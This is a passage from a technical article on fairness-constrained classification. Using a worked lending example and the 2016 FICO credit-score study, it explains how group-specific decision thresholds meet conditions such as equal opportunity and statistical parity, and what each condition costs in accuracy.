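| Statistical parity | 50% | 96% | 34.7% |

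### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

Some models output only a yes or a no. Hardt and colleagues handle these by choosing four probabilities. For each of the two groups, they set the chance that a person whom the model accepts gets a final yes, and the chance that a person whom it rejects gets one. If these chances are *p* and *q* in group A, then

A's true positive rate = 0.8*p* + 0.2*q*,

because the original rule accepts 80% of A's repayers and rejects 20%. The false positive rate and the expected number of errors are also weighted sums of the probabilities. Finding the best four numbers is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly.

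Without scores, the lender's best way to satisfy equal opportunity is to leave B's decisions alone and reject a fifth of A's accepted applicants at random, which lowers A's true positive rate from 80% to 64%. Raising B's rate would lose even more correct decisions, because the lender would have to pick at random from the 800 people it rejected in B, of whom only 90 would repay. With scores, it can accept the 100 people in B who scored 0.4, of whom 40 would repay. Equal opportunity loses 120 correct decisions without scores and 20 with them, so it is worth keeping the scores when a model produces them.

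### Relaxed conditions

If the lender may leave a small gap in equalized odds, the groups no longer have to share a single point, and searching along one curve is not enough. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, solve this version with another linear program, which they developed so that they could compare fairness methods at equal levels of violation. It works as follows:

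1. Plot each group's ROC curve and fill in any dents with straight lines, since mixing thresholds can reach those points.
2. Give each group its own point, anywhere in the area under its curve.
3. Require that no two groups' points differ by more than a tolerance *r* in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.
4. Among the points that satisfy this, find those with the lowest total cost of false positives and false negatives.
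5. Convert each group's point back into a threshold or a mixture.

When *r* is zero, the points must coincide, which gives exact equalized odds. A small tolerance can remove much of the randomness. In Cruz and Hardt's illustration, a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group's point lie on the edge of its own area, where the rule does not have to ignore anyone's score.

The equal-opportunity thresholds leave a gap of 6.7 percentage points in false positive rates, so the lender can use them unchanged only if its tolerance is at least that large. With a tolerance of 5 points, it has to raise B's false positive rate from 13.3% to 15%, which it can do by accepting about 16 of the 200 people in B who score 0.2. Nobody with a score of 0.02 gets a loan.

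### Where the procedures break down

The worked example assumes that the number of repayers at each score is known. Hardt and colleagues make the same assumption and set aside sampling error, reasoning that a few rates can be estimated very accurately when the groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. This does not hold for a small group with few positive outcomes. If the lender had records on only 100 people from B, about 25 would be repayers. A true positive rate of 80% measured on 25 people has a standard error of 8 points, half the gap the lender is trying to close.

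Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, tested FairBayes, a method that ignores this problem and plugs estimates into the formulas for the best thresholds. When they fitted it to 1,000 synthetic examples, it produced substantial violations of equal opportunity on new data. Their own method takes the scores of qualified people in each group as candidate thresholds. For every pair of candidates, it calculates the chance that the true gap exceeds a tolerance α. It discards pairs for which this chance is above a limit δ and picks the remaining pair with the lowest estimated error.

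The guarantee requires a minimum number of qualified people in each group,

*n* ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − α).

For a gap of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, *n* is 72. For a gap of at most 1 point, it is 368. Since a quarter of B's members repay, the lender would need records on about 290 people from B for the 5-point limit and about 1,470 for the 1-point limit. Samples of this size ensure only that some pair of thresholds meets the limit, and that pair may be inaccurate. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives guarantees of this kind for several fairness conditions.

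Statistical parity is easier to estimate because the estimate uses every member of the group, but it is still unreliable for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) split the COMPAS and Adult data at random 20 times and compared the statistical parity gap in each split with a fixed limit. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits. A lender that tuned its thresholds on one such split could easily be correcting a gap that arose by chance.

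Tied scores can also make it impossible to reach a target rate with a threshold alone. The formulas for the best thresholds usually assume that scores vary continuously, so that a tiny change in a threshold changes the decision for only a few people. In the example, B's acceptance rate jumps from 30% to 50% as the threshold passes 0.2, so no threshold gives exactly the 40% that the four-fifths rule requires. COMPAS has ten possible scores and so allows only 11 different thresholds. The decision-maker can choose randomly among tied people, as the lender did, or accept all of them and overshoot the target. Random choice meets the target but treats people with identical scores differently, which may be hard to defend to those who are rejected.

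Groups can also overlap. If the lender sets one threshold by race and another by sex, a black woman has two thresholds and the lender needs a way to combine them. It can treat every combination as a separate group. Equal rates across all the combinations guarantee equal rates by race and by sex, and they rule out cases like the one in which a court detained every harmless blue man. But four races, two sexes and three age bands make 24 groups. With at least 72 qualified people in each, the lender needs records on 1,728 repayers spread evenly across the groups, and few data sets are that balanced.

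Finally, thresholds can become wrong after the lender sets them. Suppose a recession moves 100 of B's 200 best applicants from a score of 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves A unchanged. B's base rate falls from 25% to 19%. With the equal-opportunity threshold of 0.3, the lender now approves 63% of B's repayers instead of 80%, while A's rate stays at 80%.

A change in the base rate does not always have this effect. If B had half as many repayers, but repayers and defaulters each kept their old spread of scores, the true and false positive rates would stay the same. But under the statistical-parity thresholds, B's approval rate would fall from 50% to about 42%, because more of the group would be defaulters. The lender would notice this immediately from its own decisions. A change in the true positive rate is harder to detect, because that rate depends on outcomes the lender learns late or never. Fairlearn's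 *Frequently asked questions* recommends checking for changes in the data within vulnerable subgroups after deployment.

### Software

Fairlearn's tool for setting group-specific thresholds, ThresholdOptimizer, takes a model, a fairness condition, an objective such as accuracy, and data with outcomes and groups. For statistical parity or equal opportunity, it tries a grid of values, 1,000 by default, for the rate that must be equal across groups. It calculates the objective at each value, weighting groups by size, then keeps the best value and returns a rule for each group. This is slower than ternary search but does not rely on convexity.

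In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, a model uses hospital records to predict whether diabetes patients will be readmitted, and Fairlearn equalizes the true positive rates for men and women. It applies a threshold of 0.110 to women with probability 63% and a threshold of 0.096 with probability 37%, so a woman whose score falls between the two has a 37% chance of a positive prediction. It almost always applies a threshold of 0.104 to men. The thresholds are low because the example maximizes balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, for which the best single threshold is the base rate instead of 0.5.

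For equalized odds, the tool also reports how often it ignores the score. When the user guide repeats the example with race as the group, this happens for 7.1% of Caucasian patients and 44.5% of Asian patients, whose ROC curve lies above the others. Each Asian patient whose score is ignored gets a positive prediction with probability 51.1%. Discarding the score for nearly half of a group seems hard to justify in medicine, and Fairlearn's developers say users should evaluate such results carefully before adopting them.

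Version 0.13.0 of fairlearn, which piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates to October 2025, added a tolerance, so users no longer have to equalize rates exactly. The tolerance does not work with equalized odds. Error-parity, the package that Cruz and Hardt released with their paper, supports relaxed versions of equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive equality and statistical parity, according to PyPI's *error-parity* page. Users can also set separate costs for false positives and false negatives, as error-parity's *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* explains, so a lender that loses more from a default than from a missed customer can give defaults more weight instead of maximizing accuracy.

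Both packages require each person's group as an input at the time of the decision. If the group is unknown, a second model can estimate it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) proves that the adjusted decisions can still be exactly fair if the estimated group probabilities satisfy a strong form of calibration.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

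An organization may want to change its tolerance after deployment, for instance because a regulator tightens the rules. Methods that build the fairness condition into training require a new model for each change. Post-processing requires only new thresholds, and two papers from 2026 use a single number, λ, to adjust them all at once.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from known formulas for the best thresholds. For statistical parity, with A as the group that has the higher rate, the thresholds are

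A: 1/2 + λ/(2*s*_A)  B: 1/2 − λ/(2*s*_B),

where *s* is the group's share of all applicants. For equal opportunity they are

A: 1/(2 − λ/*q*_A)  B: 1/(2 + λ/*q*_B),

where *q* is the group's qualified members as a share of all applicants. At λ = 0 both thresholds are 0.5, and raising λ moves them apart. B's threshold moves further for statistical parity because B is the smaller group. In the example, *s* is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Setting λ to 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.575 and 0.35, which bring in the people at 0.4 and reduce the gap in statistical rates from 30 to 20 points. Setting it to 0.22 gives 0.665 and 0.17, which close the gap.

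The lender can find the λ for a given tolerance by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, because the gap between the groups never widens as λ rises toward exact parity. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, run an equivalent search for statistical parity. Each step requires counting the people above the new thresholds, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, so the search takes far less computation than retraining.

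Sharma, Koç and colleagues use the formulas to estimate the best trade-off any classifier could achieve, so researchers can measure how far a given method falls short of it. They also bound the average error from estimating the thresholds with limited data. For equal opportunity, when *q* is small and λ stays the same, halving *q* nearly triples the main part of the bound, and offsetting that increase takes about eight times as much data.

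Sakata and Fukuchi also change how the model is trained. Relaxing the tolerance changes decisions only for people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. For example, when the lender moves from exact statistical parity to the four-fifths rule, it rejects 100 more people with scores of 0.2, and each rejection adds 0.6 correct decisions on average. They therefore train the model to concentrate scores near the threshold that exact parity would require, so that a small relaxation recovers as much accuracy as possible.

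The tests of the new training method used two image data sets and two tabular ones, Adult and COMPAS, with ten tolerances on each. Each method's score is the area its results cover on a plot of accuracy against fairness, and a larger area is better. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the new method scored 0.820, compared with 0.726 for FairBayes, which adjusts thresholds on an ordinary model. On Adult the two did about equally well, scoring 0.801 and 0.785, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. FairBiNN, which has to retrain for every tolerance, covered more area than the new method on COMPAS and the other image data set.

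The method handles only two groups and does not yet cover equalized odds. Sakata and Fukuchi add that the best rules for groups defined by several attributes no longer have a simple threshold form, which makes overlapping groups difficult for this method too.

A simpler way to adjust the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is to weight the two goals directly. GetFair, one of the methods that *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates, repeatedly adjusts a model's decision threshold to maximize a weighted sum of the two, using a weight that the user picks. This is easy to explain, but choosing a weight does not guarantee any particular gap between the groups' rates. An organization with a legal or contractual limit on that gap would still have to check the rates and try another weight if the gap is too large.

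## Why thresholds are the most accurate way to meet the conditions, and what sets the cost

The lender could meet most of these conditions without using scores, for example by picking borrowers in B at random until the groups' rates matched. Group-specific thresholds are worth using only if they lose less accuracy than other rules that meet the same condition. They do for statistical parity and equal opportunity, and a little algebra is enough to prove it. The same algebra gives the accuracy cost, which is the difference in accuracy between the best unconstrained rule and the best rule that meets the condition.

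### What one acceptance is worth

Accepting an applicant who will repay with probability *p*, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is a gain of 0.6 at a score of 0.8, and a loss of 0.2 at a score of 0.4, 0.6 at 0.2, and 0.96 at 0.02.

Suppose the lender has decided to accept 300 people in B. If it accepts one person in B and rejects another with a higher score, swapping the two raises the expected number of correct decisions and still leaves 300 people accepted. Such swaps are possible until the lender accepts the 300 highest scorers, which is a threshold rule. Statistical parity restricts only how many people the lender accepts in each group, so the most accurate rule that satisfies it must use a threshold in each group.

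Under equal opportunity, the lender has to compare sets of people that contain the same number of repayers. Swapping one person for a higher scorer would change the true positive rate, because the higher scorer is more likely to repay. For example, the lender could reach a true positive rate of 80% in B by accepting the 200 people who score 0.8, of whom 160 would repay, and the 200 who score 0.2, of whom 40 would repay. But the 100 people who score 0.4 also include 40 repayers. Replacing the 200 low scorers with these 100 keeps the true positive rate at 80% and avoids 100 loans to people who would default.

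Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar exchange for predictive equality in pretrial detention. Suppose a court detains ten defendants who each have a 10% chance of committing a violent crime, and releases others in the same group whose chance is 50%. Releasing the ten frees nine harmless people on average. The court can then detain 18 of the riskier defendants, of whom nine are harmless, without changing the false positive rate. The other nine would have committed a violent crime, compared with one of the ten released.

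### Putting a price on the gap

These exchanges show that each group needs a threshold but not where to put it. To find out, suppose the lender subtracts λ points from each rule's accuracy for every percentage point of gap between the groups, then picks the rule with the highest result. If that rule has no gap, no other rule without a gap can be more accurate, because nothing was subtracted from either one's accuracy. The lender therefore only has to find the λ for which the chosen rule has no gap.

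The charge gives each acceptance in B a bonus, because it narrows the gap, and each acceptance in A a penalty. Under statistical parity, one more acceptance raises a group's rate by one divided by the group's size, so for a group that makes up a share *s* of all applicants, the bonus or penalty is λ/*s* correct decisions. The lender accepts an applicant in B when 2*p* − 1 + λ/*s*_B is above zero, and an applicant in A when 2*p* − 1 − λ/*s*_A is above zero. Solving for *p* gives thresholds of 1/2 − λ/(2*s*_B) for B and 1/2 + λ/(2*s*_A) for A, which are the statistical-parity thresholds that Sharma, Koç and colleagues start from.

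Under equal opportunity only repayers count, and an applicant who repays with probability *p* adds *p* repayers on average. The bonus or penalty is therefore λ*p*/*q*, where *q* is the group's repayers as a share of all applicants. The lender accepts someone in B when 2*p* − 1 + λ*p*/*q*_B is above zero, so B's threshold is 1/(2 + λ/*q*_B). The other group gets the penalty, so its threshold is 1/(2 − λ/*q*), with its own *q*.

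The table applies both bonuses to B, each with a λ that closes the gap for its condition. Each entry is the value of accepting one applicant, measured in correct decisions. The lender accepts an applicant when the total is positive.

| Score in B | Value before bonus | Total under equal opportunity (λ = 0.1) | Total under statistical parity (λ = 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.60 | +1.56 | +1.26 |
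| 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.36 | +0.06 |
| 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.30 |

Under statistical parity, everyone in B gets the same bonus, 0.66, because each acceptance raises the group's acceptance rate by the same amount. Under equal opportunity, the bonus is 0.48 at a score of 0.4 but only 0.024 at a score of 0.02, where hardly anyone repays. If the gap is wide enough, a flat bonus can make it worthwhile to accept people who are certain to default. The best rule under equal opportunity never accepts them, because B's threshold stays above zero however large λ becomes.

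*FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) gives thresholds for all three conditions. Under predictive equality, the bonus instead grows with the chance that a person's true outcome is negative. At the bank, B has the lower false positive rate, so the largest bonuses would go to the applicants in B who are most likely to default.

In the formulas, a smaller group's threshold also moves further because each acceptance changes its rate more. Under statistical parity, one acceptance raises B's acceptance rate by 0.1 percentage points and A's by 0.05, because A has twice as many members. Accepting one more applicant in B therefore closes twice as much of the gap as accepting one fewer in A, so the lender can tolerate twice the loss of accuracy on that decision. Under equal opportunity, the number of qualified members matters instead. B has 250 repayers and A has 1,000, so accepting one more repayer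 in B closes four times as much of the gap as accepting one fewer in A.

### The proofs and their assumptions

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a fairness condition depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, the most accurate rule that meets it needs only each person's true probability and group. Their proof starts with the most accurate rule that meets the condition, whatever features it uses, and builds a new rule from it. For each applicant, the new rule draws a random person with the same group and true probability, and gives the applicant the decision the original rule would give that person. On average, this keeps accuracy and every group's rates the same while using only the probability and the group. The result justifies adjusting scores after training, but it doesn't show that the adjustment should be a threshold.

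Corbett-Davies and colleagues supplied that step in 2017 for statistical parity and predictive equality. They did not state the result for equal true positive rates, but it follows from their result for predictive equality when the labels are swapped. Their theorem assumes that scores vary continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the best rule is unique and needs no randomness. The result also holds when the court may leave a fixed gap in false positive rates or can detain only a fixed number of people. They point out that some earlier methods for equalizing rates were not optimal. One adjusted each feature to have the same distribution in every group, which loses more accuracy than adjusting the final score.

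*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the best rules for approximate versions of statistical parity and equal opportunity. The correction is additive for statistical parity, which corresponds to the flat bonus, and multiplicative for equal opportunity, which corresponds to the growing bonus. The result also covers classifiers that don't take the group as an input, and their thresholds vary with an applicant's probability of belonging to each group.

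None of this work gave the thresholds as an explicit function of the permitted gap. Chzhen and colleagues (2019) and Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) gave explicit thresholds for the exact conditions, which permit no gap. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gave them for a gap of any size. It also dropped the assumption that scores vary continuously, so its result applies to tied scores like the lender's, where the best rule may have to choose at random among people exactly at the threshold.

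The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. The lemma shows that ranking cases by how much detection they add per unit of false alarm gives the test that detects the most real effects for a given rate of false alarms. The lender can rank applicants in B in a similar way, by how many correct decisions it loses for each additional repayer it approves. It starts where this loss is smallest and stops when the true positive rates match.

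A lender can also reach the best rule without changing the thresholds directly. *FairRR* changes the training data instead. To reproduce the statistical-parity thresholds for λ = 0.1, which are 0.575 in A and 0.35 in B, the lender would relabel a random 13% of A's repayers as defaulters and 23% of B's defaulters as repayers. It would then train a model on the altered data, with group as an input, and apply a threshold of 0.5 to everyone. An applicant in B with a true repayment probability of 0.35 would now appear to have a probability of 0.5, so the lender still treats the groups differently, though this is harder to see than with separate thresholds.

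Thresholds are not optimal for every fairness condition. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study sufficiency, which requires the rate of positive outcomes among accepted people to be the same in every group, and likewise the rate among rejected people. The lender's original rule meets the first requirement, since 80% of accepted applicants repay in both groups. It fails the second, because 20% of rejected applicants in A would have repaid, compared with 11% in B. To meet both requirements as accurately as possible, the lender would have to accept about 83 of the 200 people in B who score 0.8, chosen at random, and reject the rest. Benger and Ligett give an exact method for finding such rules from calibrated scores.

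### Ratio rules and several conditions at once

The penalty on the gap works well when the lender limits the difference between two groups' rates. Celis and colleagues wanted a single algorithm that could handle ratio rules such as the four-fifths rule, any number of groups, and rates such as the false discovery rate, whose denominator depends on the decisions. A ratio rule on those rates can make the optimization non-convex, so a search might settle on a classifier that is only locally best.

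The algorithm guesses the range in which the groups' rates will fall. Suppose the lender wants a ratio of at least 0.8 and accepts an error of 0.01. The algorithm then sets up 80 smaller problems. The 40th requires every group's rate to lie between 39% and 50%, the 41st between 40% and 51.25%, and so on. The limits within each problem are fixed numbers, which removes the difficulty with the false discovery rate. With a limit of 20%, for instance, defaulters may make up at most a fifth of the people accepted, and checking this only requires comparing two counts.

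Each smaller problem has a separate multiplier for every group, and a convex program finds the best multipliers. The algorithm solves all 80 problems and keeps the most accurate answer. For the lender, that answer comes from the 40th problem, which accepts 50% of A and 39% of B and loses 74 correct decisions. The exact four-fifths rule would accept 40% of B and lose 80. The two differ because of the permitted error. Reducing this error would bring the answer closer to the exact rule but require solving more problems. The number of problems grows much faster if the lender imposes several conditions together. With an error of 0.01, two conditions require thousands of problems and three require hundreds of thousands.

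In practice, the lender has to estimate the probabilities from data, and Celis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this case. If the estimated probability of any event is off by at most *d*, the algorithm's error rate is at most 2*d* higher than that of the best rule meeting a slightly stricter fairness condition. The algorithm may also miss the target ratio by a small amount that depends on how accurately it estimates the groups' rates. If the estimates are within one percentage point, the extra error is at most two points. That is not much less than all the accuracy lost under the four-fifths rule in the example, so the guarantee is mainly useful with a lot of data.

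### Adding up the cost

When the lender changes a decision from its unconstrained best for an applicant with score *p*, it loses |2*p* − 1| correct decisions on average. The loss in accuracy is the sum of these losses over all the changed decisions, divided by the number of applicants. Equal opportunity changes the decisions for 100 people who score 0.4, which loses 0.2 correct decisions per person, or 20 in total. Statistical parity changes those decisions and also the decisions for 200 people who score 0.2, which loses another 0.6 per person, or 120 more.

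| Rule | Correct decisions | Lost | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 2,470 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 2,450 | 20 | 0.67 points |
| Equalized odds | 2,400 | 70 | 2.33 points |
| Four-fifths rule | 2,390 | 80 | 2.67 points |
| Statistical parity | 2,330 | 140 | 4.67 points |

Over half the accuracy lost under equalized odds comes from giving 40 loans at random to people who score 0.02. Each of those loans reduces the number of correct decisions by almost one on average.

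The number of lost decisions is a net figure. Under statistical parity, 80 more people in B get a loan and repay it, and 220 more get a loan and default. Under equal opportunity, the numbers are 40 and 60.

Menon and Williamson's version of the formula allows errors to have unequal costs. The cost of each changed decision is proportional to |*p* − *c*|, where *c* is the lender's best single threshold. Suppose turning away a repayer costs one unit and a default costs three, so that *c* is 0.75. The lender still accepts everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody else, but an additional loan at a score of 0.4 now costs 1.4 units, and rejecting someone who scores 0.8 costs 0.2.

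This changes how the lender would satisfy equal opportunity. Raising B's true positive rate to 80% would cost 140 units, while rejecting 200 of A's best applicants, which lowers A's rate to 64%, would cost 40. The lowest-cost way to satisfy the condition is now to take loans away from A, without helping anyone in B. This is consistent with the proof that thresholds are optimal, because both rules equalize the true positive rates and "optimal" only means that the chosen rule has the lower cost. A lender that wants to help B has to add a requirement, such as that no group's true positive rate may fall.

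### When the cost is small and when it is large

The lender loses no accuracy when the unconstrained rule already satisfies the condition, as can happen when the groups have similar scores or the permitted gap is wide. It also loses none when it can close the gap by changing decisions only for people who score exactly 0.5, since accepting and rejecting them are equally accurate. Changing decisions for people who score close to 0.5 loses little accuracy, so a lender with many such applicants can close a sizable gap with only a small loss.

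Menon and Williamson describe the cost in accuracy in terms of how closely the outcome and the group are related. In one of their examples, a single feature runs from −1 to 1. Everyone above zero has a positive outcome, and everyone above a second cutoff belongs to one group. If the second cutoff is also zero, the outcome and the group coincide, and a fairness condition greatly reduces accuracy. As that cutoff moves away from zero, the two become less closely related, and the lender can have more fairness without losing accuracy. When there is a loss, it rises in a straight line as more fairness is required, because the outcomes are certain and every changed decision is a definite error. When Menon and Williamson replace the certain outcomes with probabilities that rise gradually along the feature, the line becomes a curve.

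Zeng and colleagues prove that if the lender measures the gap as a difference, closing each additional point loses at least as much accuracy as closing the one before. In the example, the original gap in statistical parity is 30 points. Closing the first ten loses 20 correct decisions, the next ten another 60 and the last ten another 60. Allowing a small gap to remain can therefore save a disproportionate amount of accuracy. Menon and Williamson also prove this property, but warn that their proof does not apply to ratios.

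A group's size affects the overall loss of accuracy in two ways. A smaller group's threshold moves further, but the move affects fewer people. If B had 100 applicants instead of 1,000, with the same mix of scores, statistical parity would result in 14 fewer correct decisions out of 2,100, lowering overall accuracy by 0.67 percentage points instead of 4.67. Accuracy within B would still fall from 87% to 73%, as in the original example. Overall accuracy can therefore fall only slightly even when accuracy in a small group falls a lot.

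### Why equal opportunity is usually cheaper

In the example, equal opportunity lowers accuracy a seventh as much as statistical parity does. This is because it doesn't require the lender to offset the difference in base rates, and because the growing bonus directs the extra loans to applicants with a reasonable chance of repaying.

Better predictions widen the difference between the costs of the two conditions. With perfect predictions, equal opportunity would cost nothing. The cost of statistical parity would rise from 140 correct decisions to 250, or 8.33 percentage points of accuracy, because it would still require loans to applicants who are certain to default. The cost then equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants. Accuracy under statistical parity would still rise from 77.7% to 91.7%, but its cost would increase because the unconstrained rule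 would improve even more.

Equal opportunity can also reduce accuracy more than statistical parity does. For example, suppose two new groups, C and D, each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 50%. In C, half the members score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In D, half are certain to repay and half are certain to default. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 500 people in each group, so statistical parity holds with no loss of accuracy. Equal opportunity does not hold, because the true positive rate is 80% in C and 100% in D.

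To equalize these rates, the lender could accept all 500 low scorers in C, which would lose 300 correct decisions. Rejecting 100 people in D who are certain to repay would lose only 100, lowering accuracy by 5 points. This case arises because the model predicts better for D than for C. Hardt and colleagues would count the loss as a reason for the lender to collect better data on C. Until it does, the condition harms 100 qualified people in D without helping anyone in C.

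### What happens when the scores are wrong

The proofs assume that each score is the applicant's true probability, and real scores are estimates. Hardt and colleagues bound the damage for both equalized odds and equal opportunity. Take a threshold, a group and an outcome, such as the repayers in B, and compare the share that the estimated scores put above the threshold with the share that the true probabilities do. Let *d* be the largest difference for any such choice. If no error costs more than 1, the best fair rule based on the estimated scores has an expected cost at most

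2√2 × *d*

above that of the best fair rule based on the true probabilities. If the shares differ by at most one percentage point, the extra cost is at most about 2.8 points.

That is over four times the cost of equal opportunity in the example, so the bound is too loose to determine whether a given set of scores is good enough. It can also greatly overstate the problem. If a model reported half of every true probability, *d* would be large, but the ranking within each group would be correct, and the lender could choose thresholds that gave the same decisions as the true probabilities. For these rules, it mostly matters whether the scores rank people correctly, provided the lender sets the thresholds using real outcomes.

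A more serious problem arises when training discards information that a fair rule would need. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct a case with two groups and one other yes-or-no feature, where group membership matches the true outcome 95% of the time and the feature matches it 90% of the time. A model trained only to minimize errors will predict yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other, because this is right 95% of the time and the feature never changes the best guess.

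Adjusting these decisions afterward cannot produce a rule that is both fair and useful. They depend only on the person's group, so equalizing the true positive rates means accepting the same share of both groups regardless of outcome, and the resulting rule is right half the time. A rule that used only the feature, though, would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90% of the time.

This does not contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which starts from true probabilities. If the model in this case reported probabilities, people in the favored group would score 0.99 with the feature and 0.68 without it. People in the other group would score 0.32 with it and 0.01 without it. Thresholds of 0.8 for the favored group and 0.2 for the other would then accept exactly the people who have the feature. The loss comes from keeping only the yes-or-no decisions, and is an extreme example of why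 it helps to keep the scores.

Scores do not always solve the problem, however. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, the model may use only one input. Even when trained to produce accurate probabilities, it uses the group and ignores the feature, and correcting it afterward again does no better than chance. They conclude that the training itself has to account for fairness. They propose using half the data to train a model under an approximate fairness condition and the other half to correct the remaining gap. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, so their advice is hard to follow exactly.

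These cases arise only when group membership is the best single predictor of the outcome and the model is too simple or outputs too little information. Neither condition is typical for a lender with detailed records and a flexible model. Anyone setting thresholds should first check that the scores still distinguish qualified from unqualified people within each group.

### The extra cost of limited data

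Even a good model has to learn from a finite number of people, and a fair rule has more to learn than an ordinary one because it also needs the thresholds. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, ask how much this adds for statistical parity. They measure how far a rule falls short of the best fair rule, with a penalty if it exceeds the permitted gap. They then prove a lower bound on the shortfall that any method must have in the worst case. With *n* people in the data, the bound is proportional to

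*n*^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+*d*)) + *n*^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

Here *d* is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the true probability changes with them, and a larger γ means fewer people have probabilities close to the thresholds. The left-hand term is the usual error from estimating probabilities, and it shrinks slowly when there are many features. The right-hand term is the error from estimating the thresholds.

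When few people score near the threshold, ordinary classification is easier because few decisions are close calls, but the fair thresholds are harder to find. If hardly anyone scores between 0.3 and 0.4, moving the threshold across that range barely changes the group's acceptance rate, so it is hard to tell from the data where in the range the threshold belongs. The threshold error dominates the error in estimating the probabilities only when γ is greater than 1 + *d*/(2β). With ten features and β equal to 1, γ would have to exceed 6, meaning almost nobody is near the threshold. In most other cases, estimating the probabilities is the harder task, and fairness adds little to the amount of data required.

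The extra term disappears when the unconstrained rule already meets the limit, because both thresholds are then 0.5 and the lender has nothing to estimate. It also disappears when many people are tied at the threshold, because a range of target rates then leads to the same threshold and a modest sample is enough to identify it.

Zeng and colleagues also give a method, FairBayes-DDP+, that matches the lower bound, so no other method can have a better worst-case rate. In their test on the Adult data, narrowing the gap reduced accuracy more as the gap approached zero. Tightening the limit on the difference in statistical rates from 14 points to 12 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while tightening it from 2 points to zero lowered accuracy by 0.3.

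## The 2016 credit-score study: what each condition cost a lender

The lender in the invented example loses seven times as much accuracy under statistical parity as under equal opportunity, but that ratio depends on the applicants chosen for the example. Hardt and colleagues estimated the same kind of loss using the credit scores and payment records of real Americans.

### The borrowers and the lender

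The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so the Federal Reserve matched credit records to the race that people had given when applying for a Social Security card. The records came from the credit bureau TransUnion and covered a random sample of 301,536 people in June 2003.

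The scores are TransUnion's TransRisk scores, though Hardt and colleagues call them FICO scores, after the best-known brand. TransRisk scores run from 300 to 850 and predict whether a person will fall seriously behind on an existing account. About a fifth of the 301,536 people counted had no score.

The case study covers four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. For each group, Hardt and colleagues knew how the scores were distributed and what share of people defaulted at each score. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months.

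Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and about 18% of people at that score defaulted on some account. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For that lender, making a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning down a good one.

### Five rules and their profits

The study compares the most profitable version of five rules:

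| Rule | What is the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Default risk at the cutoff | 100% |
| Race-blind | Score at the cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-defaulters accepted | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters accepted | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Share of everyone accepted | 69.8% |

Even the maximum-profit rule needs a separate cutoff for each group, because people with the same score had different default risks depending on their group. The Federal Reserve found that black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other people with similar scores, and Asian borrowers less often than their scores predicted. So the score at which 82% of people avoid default is higher for black borrowers and lower for Asian borrowers. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi,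 Valera and Raimundo, 2026) used the same data with a break-even rate of 83%, and its most profitable cutoffs were about 655 for black applicants and 600 for white applicants.

Ignoring race costs the lender only 0.7% of the maximum profit. Where the law bars race-specific cutoffs, the race-blind rule is a more realistic baseline than the maximum-profit rule. Compared with the race-blind rule, equal opportunity costs 6.5% of the maximum profit instead of 7.2%. With either baseline, it costs less than a quarter as much as statistical parity.

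### Who gains and who loses

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black applicants who would not default are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian applicants who would not default. Equal opportunity removes this gap by requiring the same approval rate for non-defaulters in every group. The most profitable shared rate lies between the groups' original rates, so the lender approves more black non-defaulters and fewer from the groups whose rates were highest.

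Statistical parity reverses the gap. To accept the same share of every group, the lender has to lower the cutoff for black applicants so far that black non-defaulters get loans more easily than non-defaulters in the other groups. The same reversal occurred with the invented lender.

Equal opportunity favors minorities among people who default. The scores predict default best for white people, so at any given true positive rate the lender accepts a smaller share of white defaulters. Equalized odds removes this advantage by making the lender classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict, which is why it costs the lender over twice as much as equal opportunity. Equalized odds also makes the lender more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

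### Does equal opportunity lead lenders to improve their models?
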